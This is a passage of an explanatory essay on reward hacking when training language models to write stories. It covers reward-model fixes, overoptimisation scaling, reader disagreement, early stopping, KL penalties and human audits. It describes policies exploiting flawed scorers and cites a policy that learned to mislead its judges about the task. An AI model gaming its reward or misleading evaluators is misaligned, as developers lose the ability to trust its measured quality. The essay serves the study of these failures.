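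Causal rubrics are meant to teach a reward model why one answer is better than another. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list the attributes that determine quality, such as factual accuracy. The language model then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. The training data also includes pairs in which neither answer addresses the question asked. These pairs are labelled as ties so that the reward model learns not to prefer an irrelevant answer for its length or style.

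The rewriting would be hard to apply to a twist, because a twist can improve one story and add nothing to another. Srivastava and colleagues also assume that the relationship between attributes and quality stays the same across labellers. That assumption is reasonable for factual accuracy, but readers of fiction can want opposite things.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) argues that ensembles and uncertainty penalties treat only the symptoms of reward hacking. It attributes the problem to the dense internal features of reward models, which are hard to interpret and can easily pick up accidental correlations. It proposes building the reward from a sparse set of non-negative factors and modeling the uncertainty about them. Sparse factors may be easier for developers to inspect, but the reward model could still learn a factor for surprising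 endings and overvalue it.

### Are better scorers enough?

The optimistic case is that a scorer can be imperfect as long as its faults do little harm before the training run ends. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data both improved results. They also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters didn't overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion, so a stronger policy doesn't necessarily exploit a scorer faster.

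Many exploits may also be too hard for ordinary training to find. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times as many steps as it needed to reach its best results, then looked for responses that the reward model scored above average and the gold model scored near the bottom. They found such responses for about 1% of test prompts, while their adversarial policy, trained specifically to find these failures, produced them for every prompt. For stories, the policy trained with Dynalize ended its 200 steps only 1.6 benchmark points below its best checkpoint, which could be evaluation noise.

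On the pessimistic view, closing one exploit leaves others open. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that any scorer reduces complicated human preferences to a simpler signal, so the score misses some differences in quality. Training then pushes the policy towards texts where those differences matter, because high scores are easier to get there. If developers update the scorer in response, the policy and scorer can settle on shared blind spots.

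Several results fit this account. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline under DPO-like training, and a policy found new exploits in Baldo and colleagues' retrained reward model. Adding rules may not help, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, each new term in the reward gives the policy something else to exploit. The comparison of policy sizes is less reassuring than it looks, because it included only two sizes and neither model could manipulate the scorer. Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama policy has since learned to mislead its judges about the task itself.

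Both arguments can be right. A better scorer can keep a short run free of serious exploits even if some would appear in a much longer run. But the benefit disappears if developers respond by training for longer. Tripling the number of safe steps helps only if something other than the computing budget determines when the run ends.

### When readers disagree

So far, "true quality" has meant a single number for each story, but Yang and colleagues note that even human annotators disagree substantially about creative work. Suppose 60% of readers always prefer lush prose and 40% always prefer spare prose. A policy starts by writing half its stories in each style, so each reader likes half of them. A reward model trained on all the readers' votes favours lush prose, and the policy eventually writes only that. The average share of stories a reader likes rises from 50% to 60%, but for those who prefer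 spare prose it falls to zero.

The policy has improved by the average, but by the second group's standards its writing got worse while its reward rose, which is reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that this problem has no general solution. If two readers rank policies differently, no useful scorer can be unhackable for both, because it would have to match both rankings exactly.

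The Bradley-Terry model also hides disagreement between readers. A 60% preference produces a score gap of 0.41, whether everyone slightly prefers the lush story or 60% love it and 40% can't stand it. More votes would make the estimate of that gap more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

Accounting for disagreement among readers can push a policy towards bland stories. Eisenstein and colleagues tested an ensemble that subtracts the standard deviation of its members' scores from their average. If each member had learned from a different group of readers, this would penalise stories that some groups love and others dislike, and a policy could earn the most reward with stories that nobody minds. Developers could instead choose a readership and train for it, or report results for each group separately.

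Disagreement among readers doesn't excuse every exploit, though. Hardly any readers want gibberish, a character whose name changes by accident, or a note that praises a story for qualities it lacks. A single measure of quality is good enough for faults like these, but much less adequate for refrains, sentimental endings and ornate prose, which readers disagree about.

### Working with an imperfect score

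The simplest way to handle an imperfect score is to stop training before the damage grows. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, the stopping point doesn't need to be exact. In the example with a peak at a distance of 4.5, stopping anywhere between 3 and 6 keeps about 94% of the maximum gain. Developers could therefore use a fairly noisy benchmark to decide when to stop, as long as it doesn't share the scorer's biases.

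Early stopping also ends useful learning, because a policy may still be improving its dialogue when stock endings begin to spread. In Baldo and colleagues' story experiment, the best checkpoint with penalties scored higher than the best one without them. If that difference is real, removing exploits let the policy learn more than stopping at the right moment would have.

A KL penalty may do little more than slow training down. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, true quality at a given distance from the starting model stayed the same. The penalty made quality level off earlier, much as early stopping would. They warn that this result could depend on their settings. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a KL penalty and an ensemble complemented each other, because the penalty limits how far the policy moves and the ensemble corrects some of the scorer's errors. A KL penalty is still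 useful when developers have no reliable way to tell when to stop training.

Human audits can detect problems that automated scorers share. An auditor should read many stories from the same checkpoint to spot repetition. Suppose an auditor reads 50 stories and notices a device once it has appeared in three of them. The auditor has an 89% chance of noticing a device that occurs in 10% of stories, but only a 46% chance if it occurs in 5%.

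Auditing a 200-step run every 25 steps would require reading 400 stories, about 0.4% of what the policy writes. At ten minutes per story, that would take roughly 67 hours. Many projects could spare that time, but a fast exploit could spread through most of the stories between two audits.

Small changes in overall quality are harder to detect. In 50 blind comparisons between two checkpoints, one would need to win about 64% for the result to differ clearly from chance. With 400 comparisons, about 55% would be enough. Developers should therefore use small audits to look for recurring faults and save larger comparisons for choosing between a few promising checkpoints.

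Audit results could also become new training data, but a few hundred judgements probably wouldn't go far. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. With enough fresh labels, repeated retraining looks more promising. If developers retrain the reward model so that the run has $k$ equal stages, each with its own reward model, the formula becomes

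$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With the earlier values and a distance of 8, four stages would raise the predicted gain from 0.67 to 2.89. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test it. Even then, the peak would only move to four times its original distance. Developers would also need to keep some readers' judgements out of training to tell when the new reward models had started to fail.
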